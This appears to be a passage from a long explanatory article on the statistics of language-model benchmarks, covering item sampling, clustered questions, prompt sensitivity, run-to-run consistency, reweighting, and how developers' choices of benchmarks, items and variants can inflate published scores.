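Psychologists had this argument in the 1970s, after Herbert Clark (1973) criticized experiments on language for what he called the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". *Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) explains the fallacy with a thought experiment that Clark took from an earlier paper by Coleman.

Suppose people are equally good at spelling nouns and verbs. One experimenter picks some nouns and verbs at random, tests a group of people on them and finds that they do significantly better on the nouns. Another experimenter does the same with different words and finds that people do significantly better on the verbs. Both results may hold up with new participants, because one list happened to contain easy nouns and the other easy verbs. The mistake is to draw a conclusion about all nouns and verbs, because each experimenter allowed for chance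 in the choice of participants but not in the choice of words. Recruiting more participants would make each experimenter more certain of the result for their own list, but it would not show whether the result holds for other words.

Repeated runs of a benchmark are like the extra participants. They make the result on these items more certain without adding any new items.

The consequences for psychology were potentially serious. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson simulated experiments with no real effect. In extreme cases, the common tests gave false positives at least ten times as often as they should have, so a test designed to give them 5% of the time would give them at least half the time.

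Clark's criticism changed how psychologists analysed their data, but some thought it was being applied too widely. Raaijmakers and Schrijnemakers (1999), in *How to deal with "the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, argue that a separate analysis of the items is unnecessary if the experiment already controls for differences between them, either by matching the items or by counterbalancing them so that the same words appear under each condition. Giving two language models the same questions is a control of this kind. The choice of questions then affects the comparison between the models less than it affects either score, but it can still bias the comparison, because one model may be strong on the sort of question that happens to be overrepresented in the benchmark.

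Ball and colleagues found this fallacy easy to commit with GPT-4, now an old model. They asked it to count how often a word appeared in random lists of 20 words, with 500 lists in each condition. It was right 48.2% of the time (±4.4 points, approximately) when the lists consisted of "mango" and "peach", but 29.6% of the time when they consisted of "airedale" and "aspidistra". The interval for the first result was fair for lists of "mango" and "peach" but far too narrow for counting in general, because the testers had sampled lists but not words.

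### Items that come in groups

Even within a super-population, the ordinary formula requires that testers draw each item independently. Many benchmarks ask several questions about one passage or include variants of the same problem. A model that misunderstands the passage may get every question about it wrong, so ten such questions carry less information than ten unrelated ones.

Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect. For groups of m items each, it is

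1 + (m − 1)r,

where r, the intraclass correlation, measures how alike the results within a group are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than results from different groups, and 1 if the model always gets a whole group right or a whole group wrong. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the number of independent items that would be equally informative.

Suppose the airline's 500 questions came from 50 customers, ten from each, and r is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 500 questions give about as much information as 135 independent ones. At a score of 80%, the interval is ±6.7 points instead of ±3.5.

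Miller measured the effect on real benchmarks with Anthropic's models. DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and allowing for the grouping of questions by passage tripled its standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34. Its questions gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. On MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems in ten languages, the standard error nearly doubled. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose by only a tenth.

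A benchmark that takes many items from few sources can be much less precise than its size suggests. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this on GSM-Symbolic, which uses templates to produce many variants of each school mathematics problem, like the Alice puzzle with different numbers of siblings. With 100 problems from 100 templates, a small mathematics model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across draws. When the 100 problems were instead ten variants from each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. The ordinary 95% interval stayed about as wide as before, so it contained the correct score in only 51% of draws.

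The textbook design effect predicted that the standard deviation would grow 2.8 times, but on held-out problems it grew 3.5 times. The prediction had left out the finite-population factor, which is negligible for a vast input space but mattered here because the 100-template test used a large part of a small pool of templates. Once Qiu included the factor, the prediction was almost exact.

Programming benchmarks have the same problem in a milder form. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, all from 12 collections of Python code, known as repositories. Qiu looked at the published results of 129 AI systems and found that the repository accounted for about 3% of the variation in a typical system's results. Even this small share matters because each repository has about 42 tasks on average. If all 12 had the same number of tasks, the design effect would be about 2.4, and the 500 tasks would be as informative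 as about 210 independent ones for a claim about Python code in general. The true number is lower because the task counts differ greatly between repositories.

Concentrating the tasks can also shift the average score. When Qiu gave every eligible repository the same chance of selection, however many tasks it contained, the scores on 40-task tests were 3 to 4 points too low. Weighting the tasks by difficulty removed most of this error, as it did for the airline's reversed test.

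Benchmarks don't always label which prompts belong to the same group. Llewellyn and Gray, in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, find the groups by converting each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and grouping prompts whose numbers are close together. On benchmarks of resistance to adversarial prompts, a statistical model that used these groups reduced the average error of performance estimates by 4% to 73%.

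### When there are few items

The ±1.96 in these intervals comes from the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. The average of only a few results may not. If a model gets 19 of 20 questions right, the usual formula gives an interval from 85% to 105%. If it gets all 20 right, the interval is 100% ± 0, even though the model could still get other questions wrong.

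*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested the usual method of computing confidence intervals on simulated benchmarks, where the true accuracy was known. With 100 independent questions, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they did so less often. Bootstrapping, a popular alternative that resamples the observed results thousands of times, also produced intervals that were too narrow.

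The Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian calculation were two other methods that worked well. The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, gives 76% to 99% for 19 correct answers out of 20. The Bayesian calculation starts by treating every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely and updates on the results. For questions in groups, only a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage at every benchmark size tested. The clustered standard errors that Miller recommends also failed on small benchmarks.

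The disagreement with Miller is narrow, because Miller's case for the central limit theorem assumes a large number of questions. For 400 correct answers out of 500, the Wilson interval and the interval based on the theorem differ by only about 0.2 percentage points at each end. But small benchmarks are common where items are expensive to write. Bowyer and colleagues mention the AIME, a competition with 15 mathematics problems, and MLE Bench, which has 75 machine-learning contests. They also note that large benchmarks often consist of smaller sub-tasks, each of which needs its own interval.

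A Wilson interval or a clustered standard error helps set the width of an interval, but neither would correct the error in the airline's 63.5%. How people choose the items therefore matters more.

### How benchmark makers choose

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, provide the best available count. Their search began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published up to 2024. After a keyword search and a first screening by a language model, 29 experts read the remaining candidates and kept 445 that introduced a benchmark or substantially changed one. For each, they recorded how its makers had picked the items. Many makers combined several methods, so the middle column of this table adds up to more than 100%:

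| How the makers picked items | At least in part | Exclusively |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted: define the range of tasks and deliberately pick from it | 55.2% | 17.5% |
| Criterion: filter a larger set by stated rules | 46.2% | 10.8% |
| Convenience: take what is at hand | 39.3% | 12.3% |
| Random: define the range of tasks and draw by chance | 17.1% | 7.0% |

The 39.3% figure is the sum of two groups in the paper's results, 12.3% that used only convenience sampling and "another 27.0%" that used it in part. The Decoder also added them and reported about 39%. A later passage of the paper gives 27.0% as the share that used convenience sampling, apparently leaving out the first group.

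Sorting papers into these categories takes judgment, and two experts who independently coded the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The review also doesn't cover benchmarks from after 2024 or AI companies' private tests. Still, the gap between 7.0% and 100% is too large for coding errors to explain, so most benchmark makers did not rely on the random sampling that the standard error assumes.

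Even a random sample supports conclusions only about the collection it came from. One benchmark in the review tests whether models can rewrite informal text as academic prose, using samples from Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers. An interval computed from such a sample would hold for informal sentences on that site, but not necessarily for what students paste into a chatbot.

Targeted selection can work well, as the airline's corrected test showed, but only if somebody knows how common each kind of prompt is in use and weights the results accordingly. Reusing data makes that harder because a benchmark's makers inherit somebody else's choice of prompts. Bean and colleagues found that 42.6% of the benchmarks took data from earlier ones. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare their results, and even an interval around a score doesn't correct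 for a biased choice of prompts.

The review gives the AIME as one example. Contestants may not use calculators, so the problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's AIME score is therefore a poor guide to how well it solves problems with larger numbers, which language models struggle with. Adding the exams from every past year would not help, because their problems also use convenient numbers.

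## How far scores move when the wording, the run or the items change

The AIME's convenient numbers probably raise every model's score, but the scores alone don't show by how much. Testers can learn more by changing only one part of a test and measuring how far the score moves. They can change the words around each question, send the same prompt again, or replace or reweight the questions.

### The words around the question

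Testers usually put each item into a template, which is fixed text containing the instructions, the labels for the answer options and the required answer format. One template might label the options "A:" and "B:", and another "(1)" and "(2)". The question stays the same, so a good measure of knowledge should hardly depend on the template.

Early experiments found that scores depended heavily on how the prompt was written. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 experiment in which Sclar and colleagues made small changes to templates that included a few solved examples. Accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points between templates for the same open model and task, though the typical gap was smaller. Sclar and colleagues also found that a template that suited one model often didn't suit another. Mizrahi and colleagues reported similar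 sensitivity in the leading models of the time. When they ranked the models under different templates, the rankings agreed only weakly or moderately.

Mizrahi and colleagues proposed averaging over many templates, which is expensive. For the airline's 500 questions, 100 templates would mean 50,000 replies. Polo and colleagues devised a cheaper method, PromptEval, which runs a small part of this grid and estimates the rest. It assumes that the chance of a correct reply is

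1 / (1 + e^−(t − d)),

where t measures how favourable the template is and d how difficult the question is. If t is 2 and d is 0.6, the chance is 80%. With a less favourable template, where t is 1.5, it is 71%. NIST used a related model to separate the ability of language models from the difficulty of questions. In PromptEval, templates take the place of language models.

Suppose the airline can collect only 1,000 replies. PromptEval spreads them evenly, so each template gets 10 questions and each question appears in two templates. A template's raw score would be almost useless, because ten questions give a standard error of about 13 points. PromptEval estimates all the values of t and d together, so a reply under one template also improves the estimates for the others, because it is evidence of how hard the question is. It then predicts the 49,000 missing results and averages each template's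 results over all 500 questions, using real results where it has them.

On MMLU, PromptEval accurately estimated the spread of scores over 100 templates using only as much compute as two ordinary runs of the benchmark. However, its formula assumes that a template that helps on one question helps on all of them, so it can't represent a template that helps with arithmetic but hurts with history.

Polo and colleagues interpret the middle of PromptEval's range of scores as typical performance, the 95th percentile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5th percentile as what a user without that skill might get.

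### How much of the sensitivity came from the grading

Many early tests used simple rules to find the model's answer. Some software searched the reply for a fixed pattern, such as a letter after "Answer:", and gave no marks to a correct reply in any other form. Other software compared the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers and counted the most probable one as its choice, without letting it write a reply. This comparison could miss the option the model would have picked in a written reply, because a model about to write "The correct option is B" might give "B" a low probability as the next token.

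Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that such rules caused much of the reported sensitivity. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 templates for each that GPT-4o paraphrased from the originals. Where a benchmark had simple grading rules, they scored the models once with those rules and once with Gemini 2.0 Flash, a language model that compared each reply with the correct answer.

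When simple rules graded the answers, Google's small open model Gemma-2 scored between 25% and 90% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, depending on the prompt template. The standard deviation across templates was 28 points, compared with about half a point when a language model did the grading.

The ranking of the models also became more consistent across templates. Hua and colleagues measured this with the average rank correlation between templates, which is 1 if every template puts the models in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation rose from 0.30 to 0.92 for the four open models on ARC-Challenge. It was 0.96 with either grader on MATH, where the rule-based software could already recognize when two algebraic expressions were equal.

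The results from Hua and colleagues are good evidence that the graders, rather than the models, caused some of the early alarm. They don't show how much of the 76-point gap came from grading, because Hua and colleagues did not repeat the experiment that found it. They tested only small models from 2024 and early 2025, and a single model wrote all the templates, which may have left out the odder wordings that people use.

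Some model rankings still changed with the wording after grading improved. On GPQA-Diamond, the correlation between rankings under different wordings rose from 0.15 to only 0.50 for the four open models. It was 0.90 when Hua and colleagues included three commercial models, probably because a change of wording rarely reverses the order of two models whose scores are far apart.

Hua and colleagues also had people check the grader. For each benchmark, they marked one model's replies to 50 questions under all 12 templates. On 27% of the questions, the replies were right under some templates and wrong under others, and on GPQA-Diamond the figure was 48%. The models always chose the most probable token, so random sampling does not explain these differences.

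The benchmark averages stayed steady because gains on some questions offset losses on others. A customer who asks only one question may still get a wrong answer because of how they worded it.

Wording still matters for newer models that work as agents. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks. They used 165 tasks from GAIA that involve browsing the web and working with files, and 26 tasks from τ-bench in which agents handle simulated airline customer service, such as changing bookings and issuing refunds.

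GPT-4o rewrote the instructions for each task five times without changing their meaning, much as a customer might write "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". The researchers divided an agent's accuracy on the rewritten instructions by its accuracy on the originals, capping the ratio at 1 if accuracy improved. An agent that fell from 80% to 72% would get 0.9. The ratio varied substantially between models and was generally only a little higher for the latest ones. Most agents coped well, however, when the researchers made tools fail 20% of the time or changed the format of the data.

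### The same prompt again

Suppose the airline is choosing between two versions of its assistant, and both score 80% on its 500 questions. The steady version always gets the same 100 questions wrong. The erratic version has an 80% chance of being right on every question. If the airline ran the erratic version twice, about 160 questions would be answered correctly in one run and incorrectly in the other, but the two scores would typically differ by only two or three points.

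The airline could have a human answer the 100 questions that the steady version gets wrong, since asking that version again would not help. It could ask the erratic version each question five times and use the majority answer, which would be right about 94% of the time if the errors were independent.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), written by the researchers who ran the agent study, asks NIST to recommend that testers report this difference. At the time, the study covered 14 models and more than 500 benchmark runs. Its twelve metrics cover how consistent agents are, how well they withstand changes in their instructions and surroundings, whether their stated confidence predicts success, and how much harm their failures could do.

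To measure consistency, Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times. If p is the share of successful runs on a task, an agent's consistency is the average over all tasks of

(2p − 1)².

An agent's consistency score on a task is 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times in five, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times in five. An agent that fails every task on every run therefore gets a perfect score, so consistency has to be read together with accuracy.

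Consistency was low for all 15 models, even though the team set the temperature to zero wherever a provider allowed it. Across runs, agents tended to take similar kinds of actions in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. The study used only two benchmarks, with one harness for each, and ended before the release of GPT-6 and Gemini 4.

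Google DeepMind tested newer models on much easier tasks in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 24, 2026). Eighteen models answered each of 544 prompts six times. For one prompt, the model has to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those in front with no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families, each with an original and three variants. The variants require the same skill but change details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture, and the correct answer may be different.

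The six replies to a prompt give several measures. If five of the six are right, a single reply has an 83% chance of being right. There are 15 ways to pick four of the six replies, and in five of them all four are right, so the chance of four correct replies is 33%. The chance that at least one of the four is right is 100%. Averaged over prompts or families, the results for five of the models were:

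| Model | One reply right | At least one of four right | All four right | All 16 right across a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra's results hardly changed when a prompt was repeated. It got all four replies to a prompt right 97.5% of the time. If each reply had an independent 97.8% chance of being right, that figure would have been 91%. It was higher because the model's errors were concentrated on a few prompts that it nearly always got wrong. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small and fast model, was much less consistent.

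The last column falls much further, partly because a family counts as solved only if all 16 replies are right, so small error rates add up. If Gemini 4 Carbon had a 93.8% chance of getting all four replies right on each prompt, independently of the others, it would solve 77.4% of families. It solved 80.5%, so when it failed one prompt, it was only slightly more likely than usual to fail the others in the same family.

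One family of spatial puzzles had four prompts. On one of them, 15 of the 18 models failed at least once, and 72% of all replies were wrong, compared with 3% of replies to the other three. A tester who had tried just those three would have expected the fourth to be easy.

Crude answer matching does not explain these failures, because a language model graded the replies. When Claude Fable 5.2 reviewed the failures, it flagged only 3% of the answers marked wrong as possibly correct. However, Kelly and colleagues counted refusals as failures, which lowered Claude Opus 5.5's result in the last column by 4.4 points.

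The selection favoured prompts that models find hard, so the percentages are not failure rates for everyday questions. The team kept an original prompt only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once, and it filtered the variants in a similar way with seven models. It also removed a family if fewer than three of four people could solve the original prompt. People working alone without tools were right 90.8% of the time on the remaining originals. Sixteen of the 18 tested models came out after the team had finished collecting prompts, so the failures were not limited to the models used for filtering.

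Rankings also depended on how much reasoning the testers allowed. At the highest setting, GPT-6.2 Astra solved 92.4% of families and Gemini 4 Neon solved 85.8%. At the low setting, Gemini 4 Neon led 86.8% to 74.3%. More runs at either setting would not settle which model ranks higher, because the setting is part of the harness. The low-setting scores are the relevant ones for a company that can only afford short reasoning.

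### Different questions and different weights

Replacing or removing items can change scores even when the test is still meant to measure the same thing. Other researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions, in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. Rabanser and colleagues compared accuracy on all 50 tasks with accuracy on the remaining 26, and found it consistently and significantly higher on the 26.

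A benchmark's average score depends on how much each item counts, even when the items are sound. In *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) reweighted the items in four benchmarks. They used 8 to 14 models for each, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, all of which are now old.

In one experiment, researchers drew 100,000 sets of random weights for the prompts in four benchmarks. A model's score could change by up to 10% on three of them and by up to 3% on CNN/Daily Mail, which tests summaries of news stories. The two best models on ANLI, a test of whether a statement follows from a short text, changed places in about half of the draws, but models almost never changed places on CNN/Daily Mail.

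The random weights are weaker evidence about the mix of questions than they seem, because they favour no type of question. They have about the same effect as drawing a new random sample of the same size. For ANLI's 1,200 questions and a score between 60% and 80%, the standard error is about 1.2 to 1.4 points, so the highest and lowest of 100,000 draws would be roughly 10 to 12 points apart by chance. The swaps at the top show that the two best models were practically tied on ANLI, which an error bar on the difference between their scores would also have shown.

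In other experiments, Ailem and colleagues systematically changed how much each question counted. They grouped questions that the same models tended to get right or wrong, then either counted only one typical question from each group or gave more weight to the questions least typical of their group. Some models moved by as many as five places in the ranking.

They also rebuilt ANLI one question at a time, always adding the question least similar in meaning to those already chosen. After 400 questions, every model scored about 50%, so the best and worst models looked alike. When they added questions at random instead, the scores stayed close to those on the full benchmark, and a third of ANLI was enough to reproduce its results.

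*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) examines the mix of subjects in benchmarks and introduces BenchHub, a collection of 54 benchmarks with 839,000 items in ten languages, mainly English and Korean. A small language model labelled each item by subject, with 87% accuracy in a check. The mix can differ considerably between benchmarks with similar aims. Questions about the humanities and social sciences make up 25.5% of Chatbot Arena, where users compare models on their own questions, but more than half of MMLU and of MixEval, another general test.

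The researchers then built 1,000-item tests in four ways, 100 times each. They drew items at random, balanced them by subject, or copied the subject mix of MixEval or Chatbot Arena. They gave the tests to 15 open models. On average, a model's accuracy differed by 3.39 points in English and 4.95 in Korean between the most and least favourable of the four methods. The largest differences for any model were 4.95 points in English and 7.25 in Korean.

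The models' ranks also changed. For each model and each pair of methods, the researchers checked whether the model's ranks over the 100 tests differed more than chance would explain. They did in 53.3% of comparisons in English and 54.4% in Korean. With 100 tests per method, even a slight shift in average rank can be statistically significant, so these figures don't mean that half of the models changed places. More directly, 29.5% of pairs of models changed order between science questions and questions about art and sports.

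Changing the test items can affect which model a company buys. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* gives the example of an English-language legal chatbot. Qwen3-Next-80B came first and Qwen3-30B second on a test balanced across subjects, but Qwen3-30B came first on legal questions that required reasoning and free-form answers.

### When new weights reverse a ranking

Suppose model A scores 90% on coding tasks and 60% on writing tasks, while model B scores 75% on coding and 80% on writing. If coding has a weight of w and writing has the rest, their overall scores are

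A: 90w + 60(1 − w)

B: 75w + 80(1 − w).

A gains 15w points from its lead in coding and loses 20(1 − w) points from its deficit in writing. It is ahead overall only if 15w > 20(1 − w), so w must be greater than 20/35, or about 57%.

| Weight of coding | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 69.0% | 78.5% |
| 50% | 75.0% | 77.5% |
| 57.1% | 77.1% | 77.1% |
| 70% | 81.0% | 76.5% |

An equal split isn't neutral, because it puts B ahead. Benchmark makers set weights by how many tasks of each kind they include, even if they never think about it. A benchmark with 700 coding tasks and 300 writing tasks gives coding 70% of the weight.

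Changing the weights can't reverse every ranking. If B led on both coding and writing, no mix of the two would put A ahead, although dividing the categories further, for example by programming language, might make that possible. Readers can apply their own weights if the tester publishes the score for each category. They can't work out which model would be better for a newspaper from the overall scores alone, 81.0% for A and 76.5% for B.

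### What averaging removes

Averaging reduces the effect of chance variation. For the erratic assistant, the score from a single run of the 500 questions has a standard error of 1.8 points from run-to-run variation, and averaging ten runs reduces it to about 0.6. If scores under different templates have a standard deviation of two points, the average over 16 templates drawn at random from a large pool has a standard error of half a point. Adding more items chosen in the same way reduces the error due to which items happened to be selected.

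None of this changes the 57% threshold. More runs, templates and items would make the four category scores for A and B more precise, but testers would still need to decide how much coding should count.

Testers also have to decide which average to use. A customer who asks one question cares about the chance that a single reply is right, which was 95.6% for Gemini 4 Carbon on DeepMind's prompts. For a company that needs four correct replies in a row, the relevant figure is 93.8%, and for a programmer who can check each reply and discard the bad ones, it is 97.0%. More runs would make each figure more precise but would not bring them closer together.

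An average over 100 templates describes a model's performance on those templates, but the airline will write one set of instructions and keep it. It should therefore test the model with those instructions and vary the wording of the questions, because customers will phrase the same request in many ways.

A software company that uses a model for coding 80% of the time should choose A, which would score 84% on that mix of tasks, compared with 76% for B, while a newspaper that uses a model mostly for writing should choose B. The developers of A and B each have a reason to prefer the mix that ranks their own model first.

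## How a tester's choices can favour its own models

A developer can favour its own model without publishing any false numbers. Before announcing a model, it decides which benchmarks to show, which items to count, which version of the model to enter, how to run rival models and who marks the answers. Any of these decisions can bias the comparison.

Leech, Vazquez and colleagues (2024), in *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning*, list 44 practices that can make a published result misleading, nearly all of them short of fraud. Some are forms of contamination, in which test material gets into a model's training. Others are forms of misreporting, such as claiming that a model can reason because it did well on one narrow benchmark. A tester's choices mostly come under what they call cherrypicking, which means trying several runs or settings and reporting the favourable ones. They speak of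 hacking when testers pick a setting after seeing the results, and of nerfing when testers weaken a rival, for example by putting less work into its prompts. They also judged whether each practice could plausibly happen by accident:

| What the tester does | Name | Accidental? |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses easier benchmarks | Benchmark hacking | Plausibly |
| Cuts down a benchmark until its model wins | Subset hacking | No |
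| Trains with many random seeds and keeps the best | Golden seed | No |
| Chooses the best harness after seeing the results | Harness hacking | No |
| Chooses the best prompt after seeing the results | Prompt hacking | Plausibly |
| Works less on the rivals' prompts | Prompt nerfing | Plausibly |
| Leaves out unfavourable results | File drawer | No |

The last column describes the practices, not any particular company. Someone reading a table of scores usually can't tell whether a company picked a harness because it gave the highest score or because its engineers always use it. Even honest choices can favour a company's own model, because its engineers know which settings suit that model and have to guess which suit a rival's. Leech and colleagues show that the practices exist, but they don't estimate how common they are or how much they add to scores.

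### Choosing which benchmarks and rivals to show

Suppose two models are equally good overall, and each beats the other on 10 of 20 benchmarks. The company that made one of them can show its own model winning every time by publishing only the 10 results in its favour.

Anthropic reported results on ten standard benchmarks when it announced Claude 3 in March 2024. Chan's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024) pointed out that OpenAI's post about GPT-4o two months later included only six of them. Chan wondered whether GPT-4o did worse than Claude 3 Opus on the other four. That would explain the omissions, but companies also drop benchmarks that have become too easy or turned out to be faulty. OpenAI stopped using one programming benchmark because of contamination, as it explained in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*. The best models now also solve nearly all of that benchmark's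 tasks. Vals AI's archived results page, *SWE-bench Verified*, lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2%.

A company also chooses which rival models to compare with its own. Anthropic compared Claude 3 with the March 2023 version of GPT-4, although OpenAI had since released the stronger GPT-4 Turbo. On MMLU, Claude 3 Opus led the older GPT-4 by 86.8% to 86.4%. Chan found that GPT-4 Turbo beat Claude 3 Opus on more than half of the benchmarks on which both had results. Leech and colleagues cite Anthropic's comparison as an example of a weak baseline, but Chan thought it reasonable for Anthropic to use the scores OpenAI had published with GPT-4. Having used all the models, Chan also thought that Claude 3 really was slightly better.

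A more recent table, in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* from early September 2026, gives the company's new model 74.1% on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks. That is the highest score in its row, but the table omits Muse Spark 1.3, for which Meta had just reported 75.4%. OpenAI may have left that model out because it was ahead, or may not have had time to add a model released the same week.

### Dropping items

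On August 5, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1, which scored 74.5% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which a model must fix a problem in real software. Two days later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reported 74.9% for GPT-5. Anthropic counted all 500 tasks, but OpenAI left out 23 that it said could not run on its infrastructure.

A score of 74.9% on 477 tasks means about 357 solved. How GPT-5 would have done on all 500 depends on the 23 missing tasks:

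| Missing tasks solved | GPT-5 on all 500 tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 71.5% |
| 15 | 74.5% |
| 17 (the same rate as on the others) | 74.9% |
| All 23 | 76.1% |

Counting the missing tasks as failures puts GPT-5 three points behind Claude Opus 4.1. This is the worst case and probably too harsh, since the computers running the tests were at fault. GPT-5 would have stayed ahead if it had solved 16 of the 23 missing tasks, slightly fewer than expected at its usual success rate. The original lead was only 0.4 points, or two tasks out of 500, and the standard error of either score is almost two points.

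OpenAI named all 23 tasks and left them out for its other models as well. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1* pointed out the difference in a note, so an attentive reader of either announcement could have noticed it. The practice was also common. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which describes how that research group runs the benchmark, mentions that Anthropic had used only 489 tasks for the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks, and calculated that removing them would change GPT-5 mini's score on another leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%. This suggests that tasks which fail for technical reasons need not be unusually hard, although these 16 are not the same set as OpenAI's 23.

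The possible gain is easy to bound. If a tester drops a share d of the items, and the model's score on them is g points lower than on the rest, the published score is higher than the full score by

d × g.

OpenAI dropped 4.6% of the tasks. If GPT-5 would have scored 20 points lower on them than on the others, dropping them raised its score by 0.9 points.

A tester who looks at the results before choosing what to drop can change the scores much more with the same 23 tasks. Suppose models A and B each solve 375 of the 500 tasks, but not the same 375. If A's developer drops 23 tasks that only B solved, A's score rises from 75% to 78.6% (375/477) and B's falls to 73.8% (352/477), which gives A a lead of almost five points. The reason for an omission therefore matters more than the number of tasks omitted, and a published list like OpenAI's lets outsiders check that reason.

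### Filtering items by one model's failures

Benchmark makers who want hard questions often keep only those that an existing model gets wrong. For example, models A and B might each score 80% on 1,000 questions, with unrelated errors. If the makers keep only the 200 that A failed, A gets 0% on the new benchmark and B gets 80%. Real gaps are smaller, because A will get some of the questions right on a second try and models share many of their mistakes. The filter still puts A at a disadvantage, and probably also closely related models that make the same mistakes. A company therefore gives its own model an advantage over a rival's if it filters with the rival's model, and a disadvantage if it filters with its own.

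Correcting a benchmark can favour the tester's own model. When OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified for faulty tests, it examined 138 tasks that its own model o3 did not solve consistently. This is a sensible way to save work, because a test that rejects correct solutions will show up among the failures, but it can only find faults that hurt o3.

Suppose models A and B are each marked right on 75 of a benchmark's 100 questions. Five questions have faulty answer keys that reject A's correct answer and accept B's wrong one, and another five have the reverse fault. A tester who checks only A's failures will find and remove the first five, leaving A with 75 out of 95 (78.9%) and B with 70 out of 95 (73.7%). Every removal was justified, and the tester may never have looked at B's score. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark it had audited and did not use the audit to publish a higher score for o3.

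### Publishing the best of many variants

Suppose a company has ten versions of a model, all exactly equally good. It tests each of them once and publishes the highest score. Each score differs from the true value by chance, and the highest of ten is likely to be one that chance has raised. If the errors follow a bell curve, the best score is expected to exceed the true value by 1.54 standard errors. The gain grows slowly with the number of versions:

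| Equal variants tested | Expected gain of the best, in standard errors |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.0 |
| 50 | 2.25 |

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. A statistical method turns the votes into a score for each model. They found that companies could test several unreleased variants at once and did not have to publish all the results. Meta had 27 private variants on the site in the weeks before it released Llama 4 in 2025. Google had ten between January and March of that year.

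To see how much luck affects scores, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. They also entered two variants of a larger model. The variants had done about equally well in internal tests, but they scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

LMArena, which runs the site, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies' scores had overlapping confidence intervals, so the 17-point difference was ordinary noise. The difference was noise, and a company gains from that noise when it chooses the higher-scoring copy. The confidence interval on the higher score would be correct for a model entered once, but it doesn't account for the choice of the higher of two scores.

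The two sides disagree more seriously about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper gives inconsistent figures, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena replied that these figures depend on a spread between variants that the researchers chose arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes.

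A rough calculation supports LMArena on this point. On such a scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, so a score based on 3,000 votes between evenly matched models has a standard error of about 6 points. The best of 50 equal variants would gain about 14 points by luck. With 2,000 votes, the standard error is about 8 points, and the best of 27 would gain about 16. Both gains are far less than 100 points, but about as large as the gap between the two identical copies.

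LMArena also argues that helping companies find their best model is good. Variants usually differ in quality, so part of the gain from picking the top scorer is real. If their true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and the standard error is also 10, the highest-scoring of ten variants will score about 22 points above the average variant. About 11 of those points are a real advantage with the site's voters, and the other 11 are luck.

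A score based only on new votes leaves out the luck that helped a variant get chosen, because those votes played no part in the choice. But at the time of the dispute, LMArena published a model's score once the model had 2,000 votes, counted from the start of private testing. So the votes that helped a company choose a variant also counted towards that variant's published score. LMArena planned to mark such scores as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes, but only for companies that had tested more than ten variants in parallel.

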